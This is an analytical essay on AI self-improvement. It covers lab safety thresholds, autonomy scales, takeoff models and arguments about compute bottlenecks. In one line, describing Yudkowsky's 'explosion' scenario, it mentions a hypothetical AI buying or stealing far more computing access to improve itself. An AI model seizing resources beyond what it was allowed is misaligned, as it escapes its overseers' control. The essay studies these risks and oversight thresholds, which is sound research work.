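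The February 2026 version of the policy referred to AI that could compress two years of progress into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its change log that readers could have taken this to mean doubling researchers' productivity, and in April it specified that it meant doubling the rate of progress itself.

At this threshold Anthropic plans ambitious research on security, comprehensive logs of its AI development that AI systems check for problems, regular assessments of its models' behaviour, and public risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It had launched the security projects by April, before any announcement that a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard. For instance, developers should be able to argue convincingly that even their own chief executive couldn't misuse the models to cause a catastrophe. But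 Anthropic says that it can't commit to following these recommendations unless its competitors do too. The April revision made clear that the company can still pause development whenever it thinks this appropriate.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", if it is as useful to every OpenAI researcher as a very good mid-career engineer would have been in 2024. This threshold requires stronger security. The upper one, "Critical", is fully automated AI research and development. A model could reach it by being a better research scientist than any human. It could also reach it through observed results, which according to The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026) means a sustained run of model improvements that each take one-fifth as long as equivalent work took in 2024. OpenAI's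 policy at that stage is to halt further development until it has defined adequate safeguards and security controls.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets its threshold at AI that could fully automate a Google team working on AI capabilities, at roughly comparable total cost. In 2025 the company extended the safety reviews linked to this kind of capability to cover large-scale internal use as well as public launches. An AI that does research could do most of its work inside the company without being released to the public.

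AI systems could reach these thresholds at quite different times. A system that replaced Anthropic's researchers at four times their cost would meet Anthropic's test, but a system that expensive would not meet Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind's test is easier in another way, because it requires automating only one team rather than a company's entire research staff. The speed requirements differ even more. If an improvement took 20 weeks in 2024, OpenAI's indicator would require later improvements of the same size to take 4 weeks. With the same 20-week baseline, Anthropic's would require 10 weeks.

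### Testing ability and measuring speed

Anthropic and OpenAI each combine a test of what a system could do with a measure of how fast research is going, and these methods fail in different ways.

A developer can test a system's ability before giving it important work, so in principle testing provides advance warning. But nobody has a test for whether a system could replace a whole research staff. Companies instead use smaller tasks and their employees' opinions, and both become less informative as models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the company's threshold, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It added that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

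Measuring the speed of research avoids having to guess what a system could do, but a company can detect an acceleration only after it has begun. Suppose research starts to run at five times its old pace and the company waits three months to be sure that the change will last. By then it will have made as much progress as it used to make in fifteen months, and the models it is trying to regulate will be at least a generation out of date. Anthropic partly avoids this delay by letting itself act on acceleration it expects, but this again requires judgement.

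The cause of the acceleration also matters, because a company that hires more people and buys more chips will usually progress faster whether or not its models do any research. Anthropic's policy excludes these causes, but separating their effects from AI's requires estimating what would have happened without AI. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) reports that the evaluator METR made such an estimate for Anthropic in November and found about two years' worth of benchmark gains in one year, mostly thanks to AI, with substantial uncertainty.

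Measuring the speed of research can detect partial automation. If AI systems did most of the engineering while people still chose every experiment, no system could replace the research staff, but research might still go twice as fast. This is a good reason to keep both the speed test and the replacement test. The speed test should probably have an early stage that needs only modest evidence, because a threshold that requires months of confirmed acceleration is of limited use for preventing harm from that acceleration.

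### Five levels of control over improvement

Some researchers have proposed graded scales instead of a yes-or-no threshold. In September 2026, 35 Chinese researchers, including some from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and Shanghai AI Lab, published *The Last AI Built by Humans*. They were motivated partly by the rising cost of developing advanced models, according to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. They grade a system by how much of its own improvement it controls. The table applies their levels to the coding assistant from earlier.

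| Level | What the system takes over | In the coding assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out improvements that people designed | It runs the engineers' training script |
| 2 | Finding its weaknesses and deciding how to fix them | It notices that it handles database queries badly and chooses a remedy |
| 3 | Deciding what to learn next | It plans its own course of practice |
| 4 | Deciding how to adapt after release | It adjusts to each customer's code as it works |
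| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process | It replaces the training script with a better one |

The researchers placed 491 existing papers on this scale. About 75 per cent were at Levels 1 and 2, and 5.9 per cent, or roughly 29 papers, were at Level 5. A level describes who controls the process, so even a system at the top can redesign its own training without getting better. The Rundown AI notes that sustained gains across several generations of models remain an open problem.

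*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a review of work on robots, separates a system's autonomy from the strength of the evidence that it improves. An experiment in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026) shows why this is necessary. A simulated robot used a language model with fixed weights and could change only the text that the model read, including the instructions for proposing further changes. The robot could therefore revise its own method of improvement. In five runs it clearly got better at its tasks, passing between 18 and 42 more of 99 unseen trials than at the start. It also took a recursive step by adopting one change to its method, but the experiment could not establish that the new method worked better than the old one.

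The levels are also separate from the risks the companies are trying to manage. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the tests, control access to resources and veto releases. A Level 5 system that tinkers with a small model on one computer could be harmless, while a Level 2 system used throughout a large company might double the company's rate of progress. The scale is useful for describing a system's independence, but a regulator would also need to know how fast the system was improving and what resources it had.

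### A coefficient of self-improvement

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to put a number on the rate of improvement. The "self-improvement coefficient" is:

κ = dC ÷ dR

C is a capability index between 0 and 1 that combines scores for qualities such as autonomy, generality, planning, memory and "self-revision". R is the total cost of the resources the system has used since measurement began, including computing time, paid tools and human operators' time. κ is therefore the capability gained per unit of resources. If C rises from 0.50 to 0.53 while the system uses $6,000 of resources, the average κ is 0.03 ÷ 6, or 0.005 per thousand dollars.

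The speed of improvement is κ multiplied by the rate of spending. The same system would gain 0.01 a day on a budget of $2,000 a day and, if κ stayed the same, 0.1 a day on $20,000 a day. κ therefore shows how good a system is at improving itself, regardless of how much its owner spends.

Chojecki's Autonomous AI Scale runs from fixed automation at level 0 to "Full AGI" at level 4, with "Self-Improving AI" at level 2. To reach level 2, a system needs a positive κ for seven consecutive days in at least one domain, and must keep at least 80 per cent of its original capability for a week without human repairs while the software around it changes. At level 4, it must match professionals in every family of tasks and keep κ above a set minimum across domains. On this scale, self-improvement therefore comes before AGI and is also required for it. A system that matched professionals at everything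 but never improved would be AGI under most definitions in the RAND list, but not under Chojecki's.

A positive κ shows improvement, which need not be recursive. Chojecki also defines the rate at which κ changes, d²C/dR². A positive rate would be a sign of acceleration, since it means each additional dollar buys more improvement than the last. Recursive improvement can also slow down, so a negative rate wouldn't rule it out.

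A rising index might also reflect an engineer's upgrade or an easier test, so Chojecki calculates the self-revision score by comparing the system with a frozen copy. In one example, the system's result rises from 0.78 to 0.84 after it installs a new indexing tool, while the frozen copy's rises from 0.78 to 0.80, so Chojecki attributes only 0.04 of the gain to the tool. Evaluators then have to remove the tool and check that the gain disappears. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a study of reusable skills for robots and similar agents, similarly counts a gain as self-improvement only where there is a control for comparison.

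The index has a serious flaw. It is a geometric mean, so any level 1 system, whose self-revision score is zero by definition, has an index of zero. If a software agent scored 0.6 on everything else, raising its self-revision score from 0 to 0.01 would lift its index from 0 to about 0.33 with Chojecki's default weights. κ would be enormous for a change that hardly anyone would notice. Fourati's version of the AGI score has the same problem with zeros, but it is worse here because the jump occurs exactly where the scale is supposed to detect the start of self-improvement. Chojecki's illustrations use synthetic experiments, and the minimum κ for the upper levels has no fixed value, so κ is better seen as a proposal for what to measure than as a working instrument.

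### Whether automating research would require AGI anyway

AI research requires a broader range of skills than chess, including reading, writing, doing mathematics, planning projects that last for months, and deciding which surprising results to believe. A system that did all of this without people would arguably need nearly every ability that an AGI needs. If so, AGI and Recursive AI would arrive at about the same time, and a separate threshold would add little.

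This objection is partly right, but AI research doesn't require many of the abilities that ordinary life does, and most of the work is done in text and code. Computers can check many of the results, which makes it easier to train a system to do the research. A company can also divide the work among many copies of a model and build software to compensate for their weaknesses, for example by keeping detailed records for models that lack long-term memory. AI abilities also combine differently from human ones. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories, which would be a very strange combination in a person.

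*ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes an open model for mathematics and web search, provides some direct evidence. Nine core contributors rated AI's autonomy in eleven kinds of development work on a scale from 1 to 5. Running experiments and deploying models reached level 4, at which AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. Designing the model's architecture and learning algorithms was at level 2, and no one rated it above 3. Different parts of AI research can evidently be automated at different times, but the part that lags behind seems to be the one that depends most on judgement, as the objector would predict. The ratings are also nine people's opinions about a single project, and they measure how independently the AI worked, not how well.

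The objection is weaker against a threshold based on the speed of research. AI systems that took over experiments and engineering could greatly accelerate research while people still made the hardest decisions. The acceleration that governments need to prepare for could therefore come before AGI, even if full automation requires AGI.

Whether AGI would quickly lead to Recursive AI depends on the definition of AGI. If an AGI must be able to learn a new job, it could presumably study machine learning as a graduate student does, and its owner could run thousands of copies, so Recursive AI might soon follow. If the definition requires only a fixed set of skills that educated adults have, an AGI might be no more likely to improve AI than most educated adults are. Requiring the ability to learn therefore weakens the argument for a separate threshold if AGI comes first, but makes no difference if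 automated research comes first.

Researchers could test how far skill at AI research can be separated from general ability. They could start by giving the full ten-ability test to the systems that do the most AI research. If those systems took over more and more of the work while still scoring close to zero on some human abilities, the objection would look weak. If research skill and general ability rose together, that would support the objection, but only moderately, because developers try to improve everything at once. A better experiment would remove abilities from a system, such as its vision or its access to notes from previous weeks, and measure how much its research suffers.

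The jobs that people keep at AI companies will also be informative. If the last of these jobs are specialised, such as choosing a model's architecture, more training on AI research might be enough to automate them. If people are still needed because the systems misjudge which projects are worthwhile, and the systems make the same kind of mistake in business and law, then the missing ability is general and the objector is probably right about full automation.

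## The argument that self-improvement leads to a rapid takeoff

"Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. People who expect it to be short start from the idea that AI, unlike a product such as a battery, may be able to do the research that improves it, so a better AI system might design a still better one.

### Good's argument

The 1965 argument of I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, has four steps:

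1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step follows from the first two, but the fourth needs the extra assumption that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers later called this the "proportionality thesis". Without it, a machine that designs better than any human may still be unable to improve on itself, or each new machine may bring a smaller gain than the last. If each machine were 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence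 would grow without limit. If the gain halved each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5, intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it started.

Good's argument includes no estimate of how long the explosion would take. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, according to the remarks in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. He was wrong about the date, but the argument is about what would happen once the machine existed, so this error doesn't refute it. His machine also surpasses people at everything, although the argument depends only on its skill at design.

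### Returns on reinvested intelligence

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the gap in Good's argument as a question about investment. If a system uses its thinking ability to get faster computers or better algorithms for itself, how much more thinking ability does it get back, and can it keep reinvesting the gains?

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction keeps growing if k, the average number of neutrons that result from each neutron in the pile, is above 1, and levels off if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, growing about 16,000-fold before the team shut it down. Growth was this slow only because a small fraction of the neutrons emerged after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, the level would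 have doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as how much growth it produces.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that intelligence behaves like uranium, but he uses k to separate three views of AI:

- **k below 1, the "fizzle".** Each further gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power, and easy discoveries run out. Chess gives this view some support, since multiplying a program's computing power only adds a fixed amount to its rating.
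- **k slightly above 1, the "combustion".** AI speeds up the economy gradually, because no single system contributes more than a tiny part of the world's progress. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.
- **k well above 1, the "explosion".** A system rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, and makes large gains before anyone needs to build a chip factory.

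Yudkowsky defends the third view partly from human evolution. Natural selection didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as it took to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so improvements in intelligence apparently didn't become exponentially harder to find. He admits that this summary is "incredibly oversimplified". Evolution is also weak evidence about engineering, because the difficulty of improving an ape's brain by natural selection may have little to do with the difficulty of improving a modern neural network.

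His other argument is better. Human civilisation has grown for thousands of years although people couldn't use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI system could do the equivalent, so its growth should be faster than ours. This is a good reason to expect some acceleration, but we can't use it to estimate how much.

In Yudkowsky's example of an intelligence explosion, the AI becomes intelligent enough to predict protein structures, and then designs molecular machinery that builds it better hardware. Although predicting protein structures had seemed to require a superintelligence, AlphaFold, a narrow system, has since done it at a superhuman level without any explosion.

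### Bostrom's ratio

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument into an equation in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Suppose the AI does all the work, so that optimisation power grows in proportion to its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially, but if recalcitrance rises as fast as intelligence, intelligence grows by the same amount each month.

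Bostrom thinks optimisation power would rise twice, first when AI reached human level and people invested more in it, and later at what he calls the "crossover", when the AI does most of the work of improving itself. He also expects recalcitrance to be low, because one missing insight might make everything else work, the system could quickly read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it more hardware. He concludes that the step from human level to superintelligence would probably be "fast" (minutes to days) or "moderate" (months or years), though he does not rule out a "slow" takeoff (decades or centuries).

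The equation is true by definition, so the argument depends on how its two terms, effort and recalcitrance, change. A reading-group post on this chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, sets out the argument in ten numbered steps and finds it unconvincing. It considers the weakest step to be the claim that high effort and low recalcitrance would lead either to explosive growth or quickly to crossover.

Crossover may be hard to reach, and the post uses Google as an example. Google uses its own search engine, but most of its improvement comes from elsewhere. If Google made the engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spent 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching, the company would save only 0.05 per cent of its working time, so its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast.

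One commenter on the post objects that developers would already have used up the easy sources of improvement on the way to human level. This objection has held up well, since developers trained their models on much of the public internet, with enormous computing budgets, while the models were still far below human level at most work. A sudden jump from reading the internet now looks unlikely, but the modern argument for a rapid takeoff doesn't depend on one.

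### From one program to a workforce

Yudkowsky's account of an intelligence explosion centers on a single system that improves itself, although he allowed that a population of AIs might do the improving. More recent models mostly describe a company that runs many copies of an AI researcher, and measure its progress in the terms economists use for research and development.

Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, was an early example. It starts with AI that could readily do 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and estimates how long it would take to reach 100 per cent. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times more effective compute, and his model's median forecast was that it would take three years. At that pace, effective compute would grow about 22-fold a year, roughly twice the present rate that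 Genewein and colleagues estimated.

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson explains that capabilities in the model improve continuously with computing power and work on algorithms, so the model doesn't rely on a sudden breakthrough. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares the forecast to skiing down Mount Everest, where the slope is continuous but the descent is still terrifyingly fast. It says Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year of reaching 100 per cent.

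The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described a similar process in its 2025 scenario AI 2027. The scenario's *Takeoff Forecast* divides the takeoff into four milestones.

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The job of the best human coder in AI research, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The same for the best human AI researcher |
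| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research vastly better than the best human researchers |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task vastly better than the best human |

The first three milestones concern only AI research. General superintelligence comes last, as a product of the others. For each gap between milestones, the forecasters estimate how long people alone would take to cross it, then shorten that time to account for AI speeding up research. If people would need ten years and AI made research 20 times faster throughout, crossing the gap would take six months.

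These forecasts are sensitive to the speedup they assume from partial automation. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* originally gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder by 2027. The same group, the AI Futures Project, revised its model in December 2025. *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than before, largely because it assumes that partial automation helps less.

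### The software loop

In the simplest version of the argument, the number of chips stays constant. Eth and Davidson examined this version in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought. They asked whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating once AI systems can do all the research. "Software" here includes algorithms, training methods, data and scaffolds.

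The AI workforce would be large from the start, because training a leading model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. Eth and Davidson estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies, each producing about ten words a second. The number of copies also grows with the size of the model. Under the usual rules for sizing language models, a model trained with 100 times more computing power needs only about 10 times more to run each copy, so the chips that trained it can run about 10 times as many copies. But the first systems able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, in which case ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

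Eth and Davidson explain the loop with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Suppose two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so that after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers will finish it in a month and a half, and progress is speeding up. If it takes six, they will need three months, and progress is slowing down. Since the workforce doubles each time, progress speeds up if the work needed for each doubling grows less than twofold and slows down if it grows more.

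They measure this with r, the returns to research, which is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. The result follows in four steps:

1. If a doubling of effort produces r doublings of software, a single doubling of software takes 1/r doublings of effort. Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).
2. That factor is the same every time, but the total it multiplies keeps growing. Each doubling of software therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
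3. With a fixed number of chips, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research labour.
4. Dividing the extra effort by the extra labour gives the change in time:

time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows three cases in which the first doubling takes six months, which is about how fast Eth and Davidson thought software efficiency was already doubling in 2025.

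| | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort for each doubling, compared with the last | 1.41 times | 2 times | 4 times |
| Time for each doubling, compared with the last | 0.71 times | The same | 2 times |
| First four doublings, in months | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1 | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 6, 12, 24, 48 |
| Time for ten doublings, a 1,024-fold gain | Just under 20 months | 5 years | About 511 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three cases, including the explosive one. Proponents of the argument already assume that research has diminishing returns, which people sometimes raise as an objection. But they deny that the returns diminish quickly enough to cancel the growth of the workforce.

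When r is 2, the times add up to at most 6 ÷ (1 − 0.71), or about 20 months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, the formula implies that software would become infinitely good by then. This can't happen, because signals take time to cross a chip and a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs. As software approached such limits, r would fall and progress would slow. Nobody knows how far above the first automated researchers the limits lie, so the formula can't predict how far an explosion would go.

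The threshold r = 1 corresponds to k = 1 in Yudkowsky's picture and, if intelligence is measured by research labour, to constant recalcitrance in Bostrom's. The advantage of r is that researchers can try to estimate it from the history of AI, before any system has automated the whole process. Eth and Davidson's best guess was that r is between 1 and 4, with great uncertainty.

### What the calculation assumes

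The third step of the derivation follows partly from how software is measured. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in capability as a doubling of software if it adds as much to research as running twice as many copies would, so better software produces more research labour by definition. How much effort such a doubling takes is still an open question, and estimates of r based on efficiency alone may miss much of the answer.

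The formula also assumes that ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months. In practice, researchers duplicate work and wait for one another's results. Suppose that doubling the workforce raised its output only 1.41-fold, while r, as measured from the field's past growth, was still 2. Each doubling would then take 0.84 times as long as the last, and the whole series would take about 38 months rather than 20. The same correction would make a fizzle less severe and leave the steady case unchanged. Eth and Davidson expect AI systems to coordinate better than people do, because they can share records and copy a researcher who already knows the plan.

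The formula assumes no delay from limited computing power or training time, although experiments need chips as well as ideas and a new model may take months to train. Eth and Davidson think more efficient methods could shorten both delays, while critics consider computing power the main reason to expect a slower takeoff.

But holding the number of chips constant makes the estimate more conservative, because companies would presumably keep buying them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, describe two further loops, in which AI improves chip technology and then chip production. These loops could continue after software alone had stopped accelerating, but they would probably start more slowly because they depend on physical work.

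Finally, the formula applies only once AI can do all of the research, but progress would probably speed up earlier. If AI did 95 per cent of the tasks, people could concentrate on the other 5 per cent and give them 20 times as much attention. People might also slow the process down. Eth and Davidson compare this to the COVID pandemic, when governments tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell, which kept the spread close to steady for long periods. A similar reaction to AI could hold progress near r = 1 even if the technology allowed it to go much faster.

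### How many years of progress might fit into one

Eth and Davidson suggest that full automation might cut the first doubling to one month. The length of the first doubling matters as much as r does. When r is 2, a first doubling of one month instead of six shortens the 20 months to about three and a half.

If it started fast enough, even a fizzle could bring rapid progress for a while. If the first doubling took one month and r were 0.7, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year. Eth and Davidson very roughly estimate that AI was already improving at a similar rate in 2025, about six doublings a year, if better and more numerous chips are included. This kind of fizzle would therefore bring about as much progress as an ordinary year, but in systems that were already extremely capable.

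They also consider an extreme fizzle, in which the first doubling takes three days and r is 0.9. This would produce about 30 doublings in the first year, or five years of progress at the 2025 rate. The second year would bring only about a year and a half of progress at that rate, and the third about one year.

If r is above 1, the model has no such ceiling. With an r of 2 and a first doubling of one month, those same 30 doublings would take less than four months. But 30 doublings are a billionfold improvement on the same chips, and there is no evidence that software can still improve that much. The forecast of an explosion is therefore mostly a guess about where the limits are. The model better supports the more modest conclusion that several years of progress could happen in one if automation makes the first doublings very fast.

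"Years of progress" is also an imprecise unit. A fivefold speedup in software wouldn't bring five years' worth of new medicines or factories in one year, because those need clinical trials and construction. Doubling research labour also doesn't correspond to any fixed gain in what AI can do outside research.

### Why proponents care more about self-improvement than breadth

Suppose an AI company could give its next model either the ability to do accounting, translation and legal work as well as a professional, or the ability to do AI research. The first ability would be worth a great deal of money and would make the model more general, but the company's researchers would still need about as long as before to produce the model after it. With the second ability, later models would arrive sooner, and one of them might be able to do the accounting, translation and legal work too.

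People who expect a rapid takeoff watch AI's skill at AI research closely because it affects how soon other abilities arrive, while most abilities only add to what AI can do now. The first company whose AI has this skill could also pull far ahead of its rivals. A broadly capable AI would speed up later progress too, by earning money for more chips, as would one that could design or manufacture them. In Hanson's model, copying human-level workers is enough to make the economy double within months. Software research differs because a single company could use its results to speed up further research, without new factories or customers.

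Governments would find it harder to follow progress that comes from better software than from more chips, because many proposals for regulating AI rely on tracking the chips that companies own or the computing power they use to train a model. If software efficiency doubled several times in a year, a training run just below a legal threshold could produce a far more capable model than lawmakers had in mind when they set it, on chips the government had already counted. Eth and Davidson conclude that governments would also need to monitor companies' research progress and test the models they use internally.

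## The argument that self-improvement will be slow and limited

Most people who doubt that takeoff will be rapid accept that AI systems can help build better ones. They expect other limits, such as a shortage of easy ideas or of chips for experiments, or the time hospitals and factories need to change how they work. A shortage of ideas or chips would slow the improvement of AI itself, while slow adoption would mostly delay the effects of better AI outside the laboratory.

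### Ideas get harder to find

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, compares research to fishing in a pond, where the fish in shallow water are caught first and the rest are deeper and warier. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Thorstad thinks AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problems themselves rather than from who is working on them.

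His main example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors per chip about every two years. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. The doublings continued only because the industry put in far more labour and money.

This example is weaker evidence against a rapid takeoff than it looks. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in those 43 years, while research effort grew 18-fold, which is only about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore went with roughly five doublings of output. That makes r, the returns to research, about 5, and the software loop needs an r only a little above 1 to accelerate. Chip progress didn't accelerate, because transistors don't do research and the industry had to hire more engineers to increase its effort. But we can't simply apply this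 figure to AI, because improvements may be harder to find in software than in chips, and doubling the number of transistors isn't the same as doubling research ability.

Thorstad is more persuasive about how long rapid growth would have to last. He disputes the claim that AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over that much growth. World population grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century, and a 1960 model implied that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion. Thorstad concedes that ideas becoming harder to find may not be a severe obstacle to going "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. His argument is therefore compatible with several years' worth of AI progress happening in one year, but not with the billionfold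 improvements that the simplest models permit.

He also points out that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. Chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. The chess result depends partly on the rating scale, however. Each extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in those odds. Eth and Davidson count how much research labour the software supplies instead of measuring its intelligence. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that such a model describes a "labour explosion" and leaves out any gains from greater intelligence.

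Thorstad has continued to defend his position, including on the podcast episode Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*.

### Experiments need chips

Researchers usually have to test an idea for a better training method on a model. If a company with enough chips for 100 experiments a month added millions of AI researchers, it would have far more ideas but could still test only 100 a month. The new researchers could help by picking better ideas to test, so the strength of this argument depends on how far good judgement can make up for a shortage of chips.

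Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. With equal weights on labour and compute, a common version is:

research output = [ ½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour, compute and output all start at 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the formula becomes 2 ÷ (1/labour + 1/compute). With compute still at 1, ten times as much labour gives 2 ÷ (0.1 + 1), or about 1.8 times the output. With unlimited labour, the first term in the brackets falls to zero and output only doubles. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the square root of (labour × compute).

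The table shows research output for several elasticities when the amount of compute stays fixed.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | No limit |

When the elasticity σ is below 1, research output always has a ceiling, but its height depends heavily on σ. Output can grow at most by a factor of 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 when σ is 0.5, 16 when it is 0.8 and 512 when it is 0.9. Showing that chips will eventually limit progress therefore doesn't show that takeoff will be slow. A company that could raise its research output 16-fold before running short of chips could still make extraordinary progress in a year.

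### Two estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimated σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute can easily replace researchers, the companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58, which would make compute and researchers good substitutes.

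Whitfill and Wu then changed the unit from compute to experiments close in size to a company's most advanced models. Researchers may need experiments this large because ideas that work on small models may fail on large ones. If chips become ten times cheaper but the most advanced models need 100 times more compute, such an experiment costs ten times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, yet companies didn't shift their spending towards researchers. The new estimate of the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

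The two results differ because they count different things as an input, and the data are too limited to show which is right. The dataset has only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for most companies' research compute, so they assumed it was always one-third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second estimate, because it makes the number of full-scale experiments constant. It also puts the same training figures on both sides of the equation, which probably accounts for some of the very close fit. The first estimate is also questionable, because accounting for the size of the companies' models completely changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right unit.

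In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is above 1, software alone can set off an explosion, provided that ideas don't get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. But if ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

The research group Epoch AI has argued that inputs in the rest of the economy are often hard to substitute for one another, and that the same may be true of AI research. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a reply to this objection, quotes Epoch's admission that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter", the elasticity of substitution. Measurements of AI progress haven't provided one yet. A doubling in the pace of progress, which is roughly what METR estimated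 for Anthropic, is possible with an elasticity of either 0.5 or 1.

The equal weights are also a guess. In a forum comment, Whitfill cited a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. If the weights should match those shares of spending, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 falls from 2 to 1.7.

### Getting more from the same chips

People who expect a rapid takeoff have three main replies to the compute argument.

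If researchers could learn as much from a model one-thousandth the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu include this possibility in their second version and find that a fixed gain of this kind doesn't change the conditions for an explosion, because it only delays the point at which the company runs into a limit. To avoid that limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at using small models to predict how large ones will behave.

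Choosing experiments better would produce more successes from the same chips, but only up to a limit. If one experiment in twenty succeeds, researchers who could recognise half the failures in advance would get nearly twice as many successes. Perfect judgement would give twenty times as many. To improve further, the company would need better ideas that brought larger gains from each success.

If more efficient code halves the compute that an experiment needs, a company can run twice as many experiments. This is probably the most important reply, since improving efficiency is what the software loop does. But Whitfill and Wu point out that the same efficiency gains also improve the company's most advanced models. If each new idea has to work at that higher standard, the number of relevant experiments the company can run does not increase.

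All three replies are credible for a while. Yudkowsky guessed in 2017 that AI researchers who thought 1,000 times faster might make progress only 50 times faster, because they would have to run smaller experiments. With equal weights, that corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.1. Whitfill also raises the possibility that the elasticity falls over time, so that an explosion starts and then fizzles. This seems quite likely to me in outline if researchers use up the easiest ways of saving compute first, though nobody knows how far they would get before the explosion fizzled.

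### Work that still needs people

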